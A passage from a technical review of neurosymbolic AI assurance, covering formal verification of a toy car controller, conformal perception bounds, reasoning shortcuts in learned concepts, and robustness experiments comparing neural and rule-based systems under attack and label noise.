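| Controller | the last two readings are within 3.25 m of the centre line | \|c + 2s − s′\| < 1.25 |

Here c is the controller's correction, s is the current reading and s′ is the previous one. Left alone in a steady wind, the car would drift as far in the next step as it did in the last. If p is its current position, p′ its previous position and w the change in the wind, then

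next position = 2p − p′ + c + w

With a perfect sensor, the correction would cancel 2p − p′ to within 1.25 metres. Sensor errors add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres, and the wind adds at most 1 metre. The total is 3 metres, the distance from the centre line to the edge of the road. The controller's error is strictly less than 1.25 metres, so the total stays below 3 metres and the car stays on the road.

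The controller's assumption about the readings holds only if the controller has already kept the car on the road. This isn't circular, because each step depends only on earlier steps and the car starts on the road. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the car stays on the road for any number of steps, using the theorem prover Agda (a program that checks proofs written by people).

If the sensor can be off by 0.3 metres, the total becomes 3.15 and the proof fails, even though the network is unchanged. A contract also guarantees nothing when its assumption is false. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines a run as satisfying a contract if the assumption implies the guarantee, so any run where the assumption is false counts as a success. If the assumption holds in 10% of runs and the guarantee fails in half of those, the contract is still satisfied in 95% of runs. A high satisfaction rate therefore means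 little unless engineers also report how often the assumption held.

### From metres to a network's inputs

The car's specification is in metres, but its network takes numbers between 0 and 1, so the software converts each reading x to (x + 4) / 8. A reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. If a programmer mistakenly used (x + 5) / 10 in the car, the same reading would enter the network as 0.825, which corresponds to 2.6 metres in Marabou's proof. The car could then leave the road even though every individual proof was correct.

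Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs in engineering terms with proofs about a network's numbers. They divide the full proof into three claims:

1. Any controller that meets the specification in metres keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that meets the converted specification also meets the one in metres.
3. This particular network meets the converted specification.

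Agda suits the first claim, but the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a theorem prover had a few hundred neurons. Marabou suits the third claim but can't reason about the road. Engineers usually write the specification separately for training, verification and the theorem prover, and judge informally that the versions agree. Vehicle, a programming language and tool, lets them write it once, in metres, and generates from it a training penalty, queries for Marabou and code for Agda. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes Vehicle as the only attempt so far to support this in a programming language.

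Vehicle can handle only what Marabou can, and Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so the satellite's change-point detection would almost certainly not qualify. Of the three claims, Longuet and colleagues had no formal version of the first, used sampling instead of proof for the second, and proved the third for the histograms they checked.

Other systems need a different theorem prover. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, gives the example of a car that must not hit the one in front. The gap has to exceed v² / 2B, where v is the closing speed and B the braking rate, so a car closing at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs more than 40 metres. A proof has to account for the cars' continuous motion, so she suggests KeYmaera X, a prover for differential equations. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the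 Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how to export specifications written in Vehicle to whichever prover the user needs.

### Checking the solver

Agda accepts Vehicle's report that Marabou verified the car's network without checking it independently. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, so the proof stops working if somebody retrains the network, but this does not protect against a fault in Marabou. Verifiers sometimes return wrong results, and Komendantskaya warns that an attacker could exploit the bugs and rounding errors that cause them.

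Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking that no counterexample exists is harder, so researchers have adapted the solver Marabou to produce a certificate. Suppose the certificate must show that x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 can't both be true. Rewriting the second inequality as −x ≤ −3 and adding it to the first gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false. A certificate for a network consists of many such contradictions, arranged in a tree that covers every case. A program much smaller than the solver can check the certificate, and a team using the theorem prover Imandra has proved its checker correct.

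Komendantskaya uses the term "proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code" for a program that comes with proofs of all three claims. She lists adding certificate checking to Vehicle as future work. Vehicle's proofs also treat numbers as exact, whereas real networks round them to between 4 and 32 bits. Daggitt and colleagues say that how best to handle this is an open problem.

### Statistical bounds on perception errors

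The car proof needs a firm limit on the sensor's error. A manufacturer may provide one for a simple distance sensor, but nobody can do so for a neural network that estimates position from camera images. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, therefore estimate the limit from recorded runs in which the true position is known. Given N recorded errors and an accepted risk α, basic conformal prediction sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

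⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and a 5% risk, the limit is the 95th smallest error. A new error will exceed it with a probability of at most 5%, provided that the new error and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

To keep the total risk for a 60-step run at 5%, each step can carry a risk of only about 0.083%, and the formula then requires at least 1,199 recorded runs. Dividing the risk this way also produces wide limits, so the range of positions the car could reach grows quickly.

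Geng and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the limit depend on the state of the system. For example, camera images blur at high speed, so the limit can be wide at high speeds and narrow at lower ones. Their software then calculates every state the system could reach within those limits and checks that none is unsafe. They tested the method on a standard problem in which a car climbs a hill using camera images, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both tests, the range of reachable states was significantly smaller than with limits that varied only with time. An earlier version of the paper, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), describes such limits as an "interface" between neural perception and symbolic verification.

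In the crosswind example, the sensor's contract could then be that, with 95% probability, no reading in the whole run is off by more than 0.25 metres. If the other assumptions hold, the car stays on the road with at least that probability. But a 5% risk per run is far too high for a safety function. Even with a single limit for the whole run, reducing the risk to one in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 recorded runs.

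These guarantees assume that new runs resemble the recorded ones, that the equations of motion are known, and that the controller is fixed. If engineers retrain the controller, the car may visit different places and its camera may record different images, so the old error limits may no longer apply.

### Lost information and machine-written specifications

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the research agenda from October 2026, applies this kind of reasoning to vehicles, drones and robots that use large language and vision models. It warns that information can disappear when the system turns sensor signals into symbols or symbols into physical actions. A pedestrian may be missing from the symbolic description of a scene, or the software may record an uncertain relation as a fact. The planner can then reason correctly from a description that doesn't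 match the road.

The agenda proposes verifying each of these conversions. Engineers would state what the conversion must preserve, such as the positions of objects or the uncertainty of a measurement, and then show that it does. In the satellite, for instance, the histograms discard the order of the friction jumps. Ten jumps within a minute and the same ten spread over several hours can produce the same histogram, so neither network could detect an anomaly that shows up only in the timing, and no proof about the networks could reveal this problem.

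The agenda also calls for engineers to check what a language model generates instead of trusting it, much as Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs. This works well for tasks with a clear definition of correctness, such as translating a program into another language without changing what it does.

It works less well for writing the specification itself. Suppose an engineer asks for a shutdown after a leak or overheating, and the model writes

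overheating ∧ leak ⟹ shutdown

where ∧ means "and". A program could obey this rule perfectly and keep running during a leak. The agenda acknowledges that a consistent specification can still misstate the requirement, and it relies on testing and human review to catch such mistakes.

Contracts could also make maintenance cheaper, because engineers could replace a network without verifying the whole system again, as long as the new network met the same contract. But the agenda reports no experiments, and it lists as an open problem how to combine proofs, statistics and test results into one claim about a system.

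### The links that remain assumptions

The satellite detector and the car in the crosswind have the same weak points at both ends of the chain but differ in the middle.

| Link | Satellite detector | Car in a crosswind |
|---|---|---|
| Real equipment to its model | assumed | assumed |
| Sensor error | sampled for chosen kinds of noise | assumed to stay below 0.25 m |
| Sensor readings to network inputs | sampled | proved |
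| Network inputs to network output | proved for the chosen limits | proved |
| Network output to behaviour of the whole system | tested | proved |
| Exact arithmetic to the running software | assumed | assumed |

The car's proof is more complete largely because the car is a toy example, as Daggitt and colleagues say. A real car faces far more complicated conditions and has other goals, such as avoiding obstacles.

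Software can check some of these assumptions while the system runs. The car can verify that its readings stay within 3.25 metres of the centre line and hand over to a fallback controller if they don't. With only one sensor, though, it can't verify that those readings are within 0.25 metres of its true position.

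## Theory and experiments on learned concepts that do not mean what the rules assume

The plant monitor's network has two outputs, which an engineer has named "overheating" and "leak". The rule relies on these names being accurate, and whether they are depends on how the engineer trained the network. If someone labelled the training recordings with the actual faults, the network learned to detect each fault from examples of it. Labelling is expensive, though, and a plant's records may list ten years of shutdowns without identifying the fault that caused each one. The engineer can still train the network on those records by passing its outputs through the rule and comparing the result with the recorded decision. The network may then learn to predict every shutdown correctly using outputs that do not mean what their names suggest.

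This is called a reasoning shortcut. Researchers had seen examples by 2018, but *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. Later that year, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) showed how to count the shortcuts in a task. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research up to August 2026.

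### What final labels cannot settle

Training looks for the network parameters that make the recorded decisions as probable as possible. The paper that introduced the term also proves that the parameters reach this maximum exactly when, for every training example,

p(C | x) ⊨ K[Y/y]

Here x stands for the sensor readings, y for the recorded decision, C for the concepts and K for the rules. K[Y/y] means the rules with the recorded decision filled in, and ⊨ means "satisfies". In words, every combination of concepts to which the network gives a nonzero probability must lead to the recorded decision.

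The true concepts meet this condition, but so does any other combination of concepts that leads to the same decision, and the training objective does not favour the true one. Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview that even infinitely many recordings of the same kind would not remove this ambiguity.

To define a shortcut formally, let g be the true state of the plant, α(g) the state that the network reports, and β the rule that turns a state into a decision. The mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if

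β(α(g)) = β(g) for every state g that occurs in training, and α(g) ≠ g for at least one state g

So the network gives the right decision for every state in the training data, but misreports at least one state that could occur.

This definition assumes that the network always reports the same state for the same fault. Real networks can also split the probability between states, for instance by giving "leak" and "overheating" half each. For systems that calculate exact probabilities, as in the 0.37 example, the overview shows that removing all the shortcuts with fixed reports also removes those with split probabilities. This result assumes that the readings determine the plant's state and that the state determines the decision.

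### Counting the plant monitor's shortcuts

Suppose the monitor shuts the plant down if there is overheating or a leak, and not otherwise. All four combinations of the two faults occur in training, and a single network takes all the sensor readings as input.

| True state | Correct decision | States the network can report without changing the decision |
|---|---|---|
| neither fault | keep running | neither fault |
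| overheating only | shut down | overheating only, leak only, both |
| leak only | shut down | overheating only, leak only, both |
| both faults | shut down | overheating only, leak only, both |

This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that get every decision right. One is the intended mapping, and the other 26 are shortcuts. For example, one shortcut swaps the two faults, and another reports "both" whenever either fault is present.

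Each group of M states that lead to the same decision multiplies the number of mappings by M^M. If the engineer adds "blocked valve" as a third reason to shut down, seven states lead to a shutdown and the number of mappings rises to 7⁷, or 823,543.

Using a separate network for each concept can remove all 26 shortcuts. Suppose one network sees only a temperature sensor and the other only a leak sensor. Each can be right, reversed, always "yes" or always "no", which gives 16 combinations. When the plant is healthy, both networks must output "no", which rules out "reversed" and "always yes". When the reactor overheats without a leak, the leak network still outputs "no", so the temperature network must output "yes". Likewise, when there is a leak without overheating, the leak network must output "yes". Only the intended mapping meets all three requirements.

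This argument fails if a leak never occurs alone in the training data, which could easily happen because leaks tend to cause overheating. Training would then not correct a leak network that always outputs "no", because the temperature network would trigger every shutdown. The monitor would make no mistakes until the first leak that had not yet raised the temperature, when it would fail to shut the plant down.

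The same gap affects a single network that receives all the inputs. The network could output any of the four states for a lone leak, so the number of mappings rises from 27 to 36, and in 9 of them it outputs "no fault" for that leak.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a similar problem with rules of the form "if P, then Q". A model can satisfy such a rule by always reporting that P is false, without learning Q. A model can avoid the training penalty described earlier in the same way.

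### The right shutdown and the wrong repair

Suppose the network has learned to swap the two faults. A seal fails, the network reports overheating, and the monitor correctly stops the plant. The maintenance crew looks for a cooling problem, finds nothing and restarts the pump with the seal still leaking. A test that compares the monitor's shutdowns with the correct ones would find no errors.

Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts do not matter if the only goal is accurate decisions that comply with the rules. A company that uses the monitor only as an automatic switch could therefore ignore the swap. But neurosymbolic systems are appealing partly because engineers can change the rules without retraining the network, and this requires the concepts to be right.

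Suppose an engineer decides that overheating without a leak no longer justifies a shutdown and that the pump should run at full speed instead. Because the two faults are swapped, a leak alone now makes the pump run at full speed, which drives the coolant out faster. The overview gives a similar driving example. A car's network reports pedestrians as red lights, which does no harm while the rule is to stop for both. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance drives on when pedestrians are on the road.

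### Accurate answers from wrong concepts

These examples show that shortcuts are possible, but not that training finds them. Marconato and colleagues tested that with three common methods:

- DeepProbLog calculates the probability of each answer from the concept probabilities.
- Semantic loss is the training penalty described earlier.
- Logic Tensor Networks replace "and" and "or" with arithmetic on degrees of truth.

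In one task, the system had to decide whether three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. In another, it had to add two handwritten digits. The training data contained every possible combination of bits or digits, and the researchers trained models until each method had 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly. On the bits, all the models had learned shortcuts. On the digits, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the semantic loss models and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks models had done so. None of the models learned shortcuts when they processed each bit or digit separately.

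The researchers then kept the separate processing but trained on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network could now classify a 4 as a 3 and an 8 as a 9, for example, and still produce the correct sum of 12.

They also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes from the BDD-OIA dataset, where a system must choose among four actions using 21 concepts such as "obstacle" and "road clear". The scores below are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false reports and have a maximum of 100.

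| Task | Method | Final answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted digit sums | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Restricted digit sums | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Restricted digit sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

In the digit task, two of the methods got nearly all the sums right while misreading almost every digit. This is strong evidence that an engineer can infer little about a system's concepts from the accuracy of its answers, although the researchers chose the digit pairs to make shortcuts possible.

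The driving result is less clear-cut. Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points to 60.5, so a good part of the original problem came from training on actions alone. But that score is still poor, and a network trained only on the concept labels did no better, at 60.3. The remaining errors probably come more from difficult images and bad labels than from shortcuts. For example, many scenes in which the car could turn left are labeled as lacking the concepts needed for a left turn.

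The overview says that shortcuts occur naturally in benchmarks, but that their frequency in real applications is hard to gauge.

### New tasks that use old concepts

Shortcuts can also develop when a system learns one task after another. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a network classifies two objects as having the same colour or different colours. The first task contains only grey and red objects, and the second only green and blue ones. The network could use one concept for grey and green and another for red and blue, and still get every answer in both tasks right. If a third task paired a red object with a blue one, the network would classify them as the same colour.

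A standard way to stop a network from forgetting old tasks is to store some old examples and mix them into later training. This preserves the old answers but may not preserve the meaning of the concepts, because the merged colours also give the right answers on the stored examples. The researchers' method, COOL, adds a small number of examples with full concept labels and trains the network to keep its concept outputs stable across tasks. They report that it beat existing strategies on three benchmarks, both on past tasks and on data unlike the training data.

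### Labels for some of the concepts

The most direct remedy is to train the network on labels for some of the concepts. In the plant monitor, an engineer could use the maintenance records to label the shutdowns caused by a leak alone. If the network learns to classify those correctly, the number of possible mappings falls from 27 to 9. Also labeling the cases of overheating alone reduces it to 3, and labeling the cases with both faults leaves only the intended mapping.

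The labeling work grows quickly with the number of concepts, because ruling out every shortcut may require labels for every combination of them. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, many of which the plant will never have recorded. A company could use a large pretrained model to write the labels, but the overview warns that such models make mistakes even on basic concepts, and these mistakes would go into the training data.

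A few concept labels may also not be enough on their own. In the restricted digit task, adding them left the concept scores at 0.1 for DeepProbLog and 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks. The scores rose to 88.0 and 98.6 when the researchers also rewarded the networks for using all the digits about equally often. The same combination reached only 41.5 with semantic loss.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) propose a method that needs fewer labels. An engineer supplies a few labelled examples of each concept, and the network learns a representation in which examples of the same concept lie close together. It then classifies a new input by its distance from the average representation of each concept. They report significant improvements on digits, geometric shapes and the driving scenes with very few labels.

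The method's guarantee assumes that each concept forms a single distinct cluster. Leaks may not form one, because a leak at half load looks different from one at full load. If all the labelled leaks come from winter, a full-load leak in August could lie closer to the examples of overheating than to the labelled leaks.

### Separate inputs and additional tasks

Processing each input separately needs no concept labels and worked perfectly on the complete sets of bits and digits. It failed on the restricted digit pairs because too few combinations occurred in training. It can also fail on complete data. For example, a network that reads two bits separately to decide whether they differ will still always answer correctly if it mistakes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0.

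Separating the inputs is often difficult in practice too. A driving system first has to find each object in the image, and the tool for this makes mistakes. In the plant, hot coolant expands and can raise the pressure, so a pressure sensor also carries some information about overheating. A "leak" network that receives only the pressure reading could therefore still learn to respond to heat.

Training the network on several decisions leaves fewer mappings that satisfy all of them. Suppose the plant also sounds an evacuation alarm when both faults occur together, and the engineer trains on the alarm records as well. The network must then distinguish "both" from a single fault, which cuts the number of possible mappings from 27 to 4. It can still confuse a leak alone with overheating alone. If the records also show when a valve closed because of a leak, only the intended mapping is left, but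 that record is effectively a concept label.

Marconato and colleagues tried this remedy on three pairs of digits. Models trained only on the sums had concept scores of 0.0, and those trained only on the products scored between 37.6 and 78.1. Training on both raised the scores to between 98.3 and 99.8.

The choice of examples still matters. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 gives the correct sum and product for 4 and 5 (9 and 20) and for 3 and 2 (5 and 6), although the overview claims that these answers leave only the intended reading. Adding the pair 4 and 3 would expose the error, because the network would read them as 5 and 2 and give a product of 10 instead of 12.

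### Uncertainty estimates that flag ambiguous concepts

If an engineer can't remove the shortcuts, the system can at least indicate which concepts are unreliable. Ordinary neurosymbolic systems do this badly because, according to the overview, they tend to be very confident even about concepts they have learned wrongly.

A method called bears trains a group of networks, typically 5 to 10, and pushes them towards different shortcuts. In the plant monitor, one network might report a lone leak correctly while another reports it as overheating. Averaging their outputs gives each fault a probability of 0.5, so the crew knows to check for both. All the networks still predict that the plant should stop, so the shutdown decision is as certain as before.

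The software has to keep track of how the concepts depend on each other. If it stores only the two probabilities of 0.5 and treats the faults as independent, it calculates a 0.25 probability that neither is present. The probability that a shutdown is needed then drops from 1 to 0.75, although every network in the group put it at 1. A more recent method, NeSyDM, avoids this with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so each can depend on the ones before it. In the experiments the overview cites, it matched or beat bears.

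These warnings can also reduce the amount of labelling needed, because an engineer can label only the cases where the networks disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

### Searching for shortcuts before deployment

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, check the rules for shortcuts before anyone deploys the system. They use a solver to search for any mapping, other than the intended one, that satisfies the rules. If the solver finds one, their program picks a concept that that mapping gets wrong, adds a constraint that fixes the concept's meaning, and searches again.

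In one of their examples, four network outputs, n₀ to n₃, should stand for the digits 0 to 3. The rules require that n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. Eight mappings use each digit once and satisfy both rules. Fixing n₁ as 1 forces n₂ to be 2 and leaves two mappings. Also fixing n₀ as 0 leaves only the intended one.

The theory covers only one-to-one mappings, in which no two concepts merge, so it would not apply to a leak network that always outputs "no". The program can also search for merged concepts. In theory, the search can take an impractically long time, because deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and finding the smallest set of constraints that removes the shortcuts is NP-hard.

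In tests on eight benchmarks, searching was fast but repair did not always succeed. Every search took about half a second or less, though the program stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts. It reached that limit on the BDD-OIA driving task, where the repair added 21 constraints for 21 outputs, fixing the meaning of every concept as full labelling would. The test described the driving task with only a handful of artificial samples, so the full training data might rule out many of these shortcuts.

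The program never repaired another driving task with 21 outputs, even after 100 rounds. Takemura and colleagues attribute this to weak rules and say the failure is consistent with the difficulty of finding a minimal repair. But each round should fix one more output, so at most 21 rounds should leave only the intended mapping, and the paper does not explain why 100 rounds did not.

An added constraint also only specifies what an output should mean. Someone still has to make the network comply, most likely by supplying labelled examples. The method is therefore best seen as a way to identify which labels are needed, and the overview still lists finding effective remedies without extensive labelling as an open problem.

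The experiments described here used bits, digits, geometric shapes and driving scenes, not data from industrial equipment. Driving is the closest to industrial use, and the remedies worked least well there. According to the overview, neither concept labels nor labelled example groups removed all the shortcuts in the driving scenes. A plant monitor has far fewer concepts, which should make the problem easier, but also far fewer recorded faults.

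### Explanations and proofs that use the wrong concepts

A shortcut makes an explanation misleading even when the explanation describes the computation accurately. If the swapped monitor displays "shutdown because of a leak", that is how the software reached its decision, but the reactor is overheating. Named concepts are supposed to help an operator supervise the system, but one who finds the floor dry may conclude that the alarm is false and override the shutdown.

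Robustness proofs don't reveal the problem either. A proof that small sensor errors can't change the shutdown decision can succeed even when the network swaps the two faults. A leak network that always outputs "no" is especially easy to certify as robust because its output never changes.

Proofs about the meaning of a specification are more vulnerable to wrong learned concepts. Suppose an engineer proves that the coolant valve closes whenever there is a leak, using the network's output to define "leak". If the network has swapped leaks and overheating, the engineer has instead proved that the valve closes when the reactor overheats, which would cut off its cooling. The overview gives a similar warning about proving that a car always stops for pedestrians when its concept of a pedestrian is wrong.

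The driving proof by Manginas and colleagues is less vulnerable, because they also checked their detector's concepts against labels. An engineer can do the same for the plant monitor by staging faults on a test rig. A network that consistently swaps the two faults gets every lone leak wrong, so staging one leak without overheating would expose it. This takes far fewer tests than proving a low failure rate, which required 684 leaks in the earlier example. However, a network that swaps the faults only at full load would pass the test at half load, so the engineer has to repeat it across the plant's operating range.

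## Laboratory tests of robustness against noise, attack and changed conditions

Before installing the plant monitor, engineers could build two versions on a test rig. In one, a network detects overheating and leaks, and the rule decides whether to shut down. In the other, a single network makes that decision directly from the sensor readings. The engineers could then add noise to the readings, mislabel some training records or run the pump at full load, and see which version makes fewer mistakes.

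A fair comparison needs the same training data, networks of similar size and equal tuning effort. The two versions can never have quite the same information, though, because one starts with a rule that the other has to learn from examples.

### What reviews of the research found

Few researchers had run such comparisons by 2024. In a survey published that year, Renkhoff and colleagues found no earlier survey of how to test or verify neurosymbolic systems, and saw a need for testing frameworks designed for these systems. Michel-Delétie and Sarker published a systematic review of neurosymbolic methods for trustworthy AI the same year. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* that this review found little work that measured anything other than interpretability.

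Interpretability is also the easiest advantage to claim for these systems. Richards and colleagues rank a system as more interpretable if it has an intermediate representation and a trace of how it reached its answer, so a system with rules ranks higher by definition. Their other measurements could favor systems with or without rules.

### The same network with and without rules

The team, mostly from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, wrote its rules in Scallop, a logic programming language that allows a neural network to be trained through the rules applied to its output. In one task, the system counted how many of five handwritten digits were 3s or 4s. The neurosymbolic version read each digit with a network and counted with a program. The neural version used the same image network but replaced the program with a small second network, which had to learn to count from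 examples. Both versions had the same training data and, where the paper reports them, the same learning rates. The paper does not describe tuning each version separately.

The attacker in these tests knew the whole system, including the rules, and changed the input in many small steps chosen to do the most harm. For digits and photographs, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about eight grey levels. The attacks on leaves and speech were weaker. The tests also covered ordinary corruptions such as fog, blur and rotation.

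They measure damage as the share of accuracy lost, so a system that falls from 80% to 60% has lost 25%. This can make a system look robust even if it was inaccurate to begin with. The table therefore gives the remaining accuracy, calculated from these losses, using the most accurate neurosymbolic version for each task. Each cell gives the neural result first and the neurosymbolic one second, in percent.

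| Task | Normal inputs | Under attack | Corrupted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5 / 98.5 | 66.9 / 91.5 | 70.4 / 85.3 |
| Add five digits | 28.3 / 96.8 | 0.3 / 85.9 | 11.8 / 50.7 |
| Classify photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.2 / 71.5 | 2.2 / 1.9 | 62.1 / 58.2 |
| Identify leaves | 86.3 / 85.0 | 34.5 / 18.2 | 60.2 / 61.6 |
| Trace paths in an image | 72.6 / 73.4 | 20.8 / 0.7 | not reported |
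| Recognise a spoken word | 86.2 / 87.7 | 29.0 / 13.2 | not reported |

The counting task gives the clearest evidence that rules improve robustness, because the neural version and the version with rules were almost equally accurate before the attack. Adding five digits is weaker evidence about robustness because the neural version never learned the task. It did learn to add three digits, and the attack then reduced its accuracy by 18.1%, compared with 6.6% for the version with rules.

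Richards and colleagues attribute the difference to the learned second stage, which performs worse as the number of inputs grows. A program that counts always counts correctly, so an attacker has to make the image network misread a digit. Subtracting the coolant's outflow from its inflow in the plant is a similar case, because the subtraction doesn't have to be learned.

Rules about what objects look like did not help in the same way. For the photographs, the researchers wrote a table of 11 concepts, in which only "has retractable claws" distinguishes a cat from a dog and only "has antlers" distinguishes a deer from a horse. Most cat photographs don't show the claws, so that concept may well be harder to learn than "cat". Leaves have visible features such as shape and texture, but the version with rules still lost more accuracy under attack.

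In the path task, the network had learned a reasoning shortcut. It switched a single dot on or off to signal its answer, and the attack removed almost all of its accuracy. Richards and colleagues plausibly link this weakness to the shortcut. But the leaf and speech systems were also weaker under attack than their neural counterparts, and the paper reports no shortcuts in those systems, so shortcuts probably do not fully explain the weakness.

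The favourable results also need some caution, because a failed attack, unlike a robustness certificate, does not prove that no harmful change exists. This kind of attack also follows the system's gradients, which indicate how each small change affects the output. Scallop considers only the k most probable ways of reaching an answer, which might make the gradients less useful to the attacker. An attack that uses only inputs and outputs would help to rule this out. The paper also describes a threat in which someone plants a hidden trigger in the training data, but gives no results for it.

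### Differences between speakers

In the speech task, the rules represented each of 13 short words as a sequence of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Richards and colleagues compared accuracy for speakers from groups with many training examples and speakers from groups with few.

The neural version had a gap of 6.5 percentage points. The neurosymbolic versions had gaps of 11.2, 7.5, 6.6 and 2.6 points as k rose from 3 to 20, so only the last clearly did better. When the researchers trained on 5%, 10% or 25% of the data with k at 15, the neurosymbolic version's gap was one or two points smaller each time. This is mildly encouraging, but the full-data results have no margins of error, so the 2.6-point gap could be partly due to chance.

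The neurosymbolic speech systems were also slightly worse at estimating their own confidence. That matters if the software hands over to a person whenever its confidence is low.

### Event recognition with wrong training labels

Training records can also contain errors, for instance when a technician logs an overheating reactor as a leak. In *DeepProbCEP*, Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues (2023) studied such errors using a stream of handwritten digits. An event occurred whenever the latest digit had already appeared within the last few images. Their system read the digits with a neural network and applied the event rules with DeepProbLog.

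With correct labels, the hybrid system could reach higher accuracy from 100 training examples than either of two purely neural systems reached from 400,000. The researchers tuned the neural designs by hand and used the best they found, but those systems had to learn the event rules as well as how to recognize the digits.

They then corrupted the labels used to train the system that had rules. Random errors did little damage until almost all the labels were wrong. When the wrong label for a given event type was always the same, the system coped fairly well with 20% of labels wrong and to some degree with 40%, but deteriorated quickly beyond that. In a third test, they mislabelled only one event type. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but at high error rates the system missed nearly every event of that type.

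Tolerance of random label errors may have nothing to do with rules. If 80% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over nine other event types, each wrong label appears on about 9% of examples and the correct one on 20%, so any method that learns the most common label will still learn the right one. If the errors all go to a single wrong label, that label overtakes the correct one once the error rate passes 50%, which fits the results.

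The researchers did not train a neural system on the same corrupted labels, so it is unclear whether the rules helped. An earlier abstract, *Robust Complex Event Processing with Sparse Data Using a Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach* (Roig Vilamala, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), lists robustness to poisoned training data as an advantage over simple neural designs, but the 2023 experiments do not establish this. Tolerance of wrong labels also varies with the data. *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues, 2021) reports almost no loss of performance with 20% of labels wrong, but unreliable training above that.

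*An Empirical Evaluation of Neural and Neuro-symbolic Approaches* (Han and Srivastava, 2024) compares systems that detect unhygienic habits, such as eating without washing one's hands, from sound and a smartwatch's motion sensor. Every system received the same processed sensor data, and some neural baselines also received the same list of recognised activities as the symbolic component. The neurosymbolic system still had a 41% higher average F1 score.

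But the researchers had produced the correct answers by running hand-written state machines on the true activities, and the neurosymbolic system also used a state machine. The system therefore started with the definition used to determine the correct answers, whereas engineers at a plant have no such definition of a leak.

### Injected rules and damaged tables

In 2024, Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques*, damaged the training data of systems with and without rules in the same way. They used tables of tumour measurements, gene sequences and census records. For each table, they trained a plain network and three versions with rules:

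- KILL adds a training penalty to the plain network.
- KINS attaches extra modules that imitate the rules.
- KBANN builds a new network out of the rules.

Only KILL therefore matches the plain network in size. The researchers removed up to 95% of the training rows, added noise to the values, or changed up to 90% of the labels, and repeated each experiment 30 times. They scored robustness by comparing a network's accuracy before and after the damage, giving more weight to heavier damage.

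| Damage to the training data | Version with rules more robust | Plain network more robust |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rows | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Noisy values | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Wrong labels | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

In total, rules did better in 13 comparisons and the plain network in 14. Most of the differences are small, with 24 of the 27 scores within 5% of the plain network's. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant in only five cases, four of which favoured the rules.

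The largest gain, 67%, came from KBANN on gene sequences with wrong labels. With 90% of labels changed, it kept nearly 70% accuracy while the other methods fell to about 20%. With three classes, each wrong label was then over four times as common as the correct one, and KBANN did well by relying on its rules instead of the data. The result is impressive, but no company would knowingly train on such records.

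On the same gene sequences, KBANN did much worse than the plain network when most of the rows were missing. Rafanelli and colleagues blame the rules, which identify only one of the three classes well. Roig Vilamala and colleagues also warn that incorrect rules could make their system worse than a purely neural one. Anyone who adds rules to protect against bad data therefore has to be fairly sure of the rules.

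### The case for better learned models

The favourable results above show that a system given extra knowledge does better than one without it, but they do not show that hand-written rules are necessary. A company might get the same benefit from more data, a better model and ordinary testing.

In one of the tasks that favoured rules, adding three digits, more training data removed most of the neural version's weakness to attack. Richards and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from 17.8% with a twentieth of the data to 93.1% with a quarter and 97.5% with all of it, while the share of accuracy it lost to attack fell from 72% to 18%. The version with rules was still more robust, but they do not mention training either version on attacked examples, which is a standard defence. They also cite a 2023 study in which image classifiers were more robust to attack when they identified parts of an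 object and passed them to another neural network. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the intermediate concepts and not from the rules.

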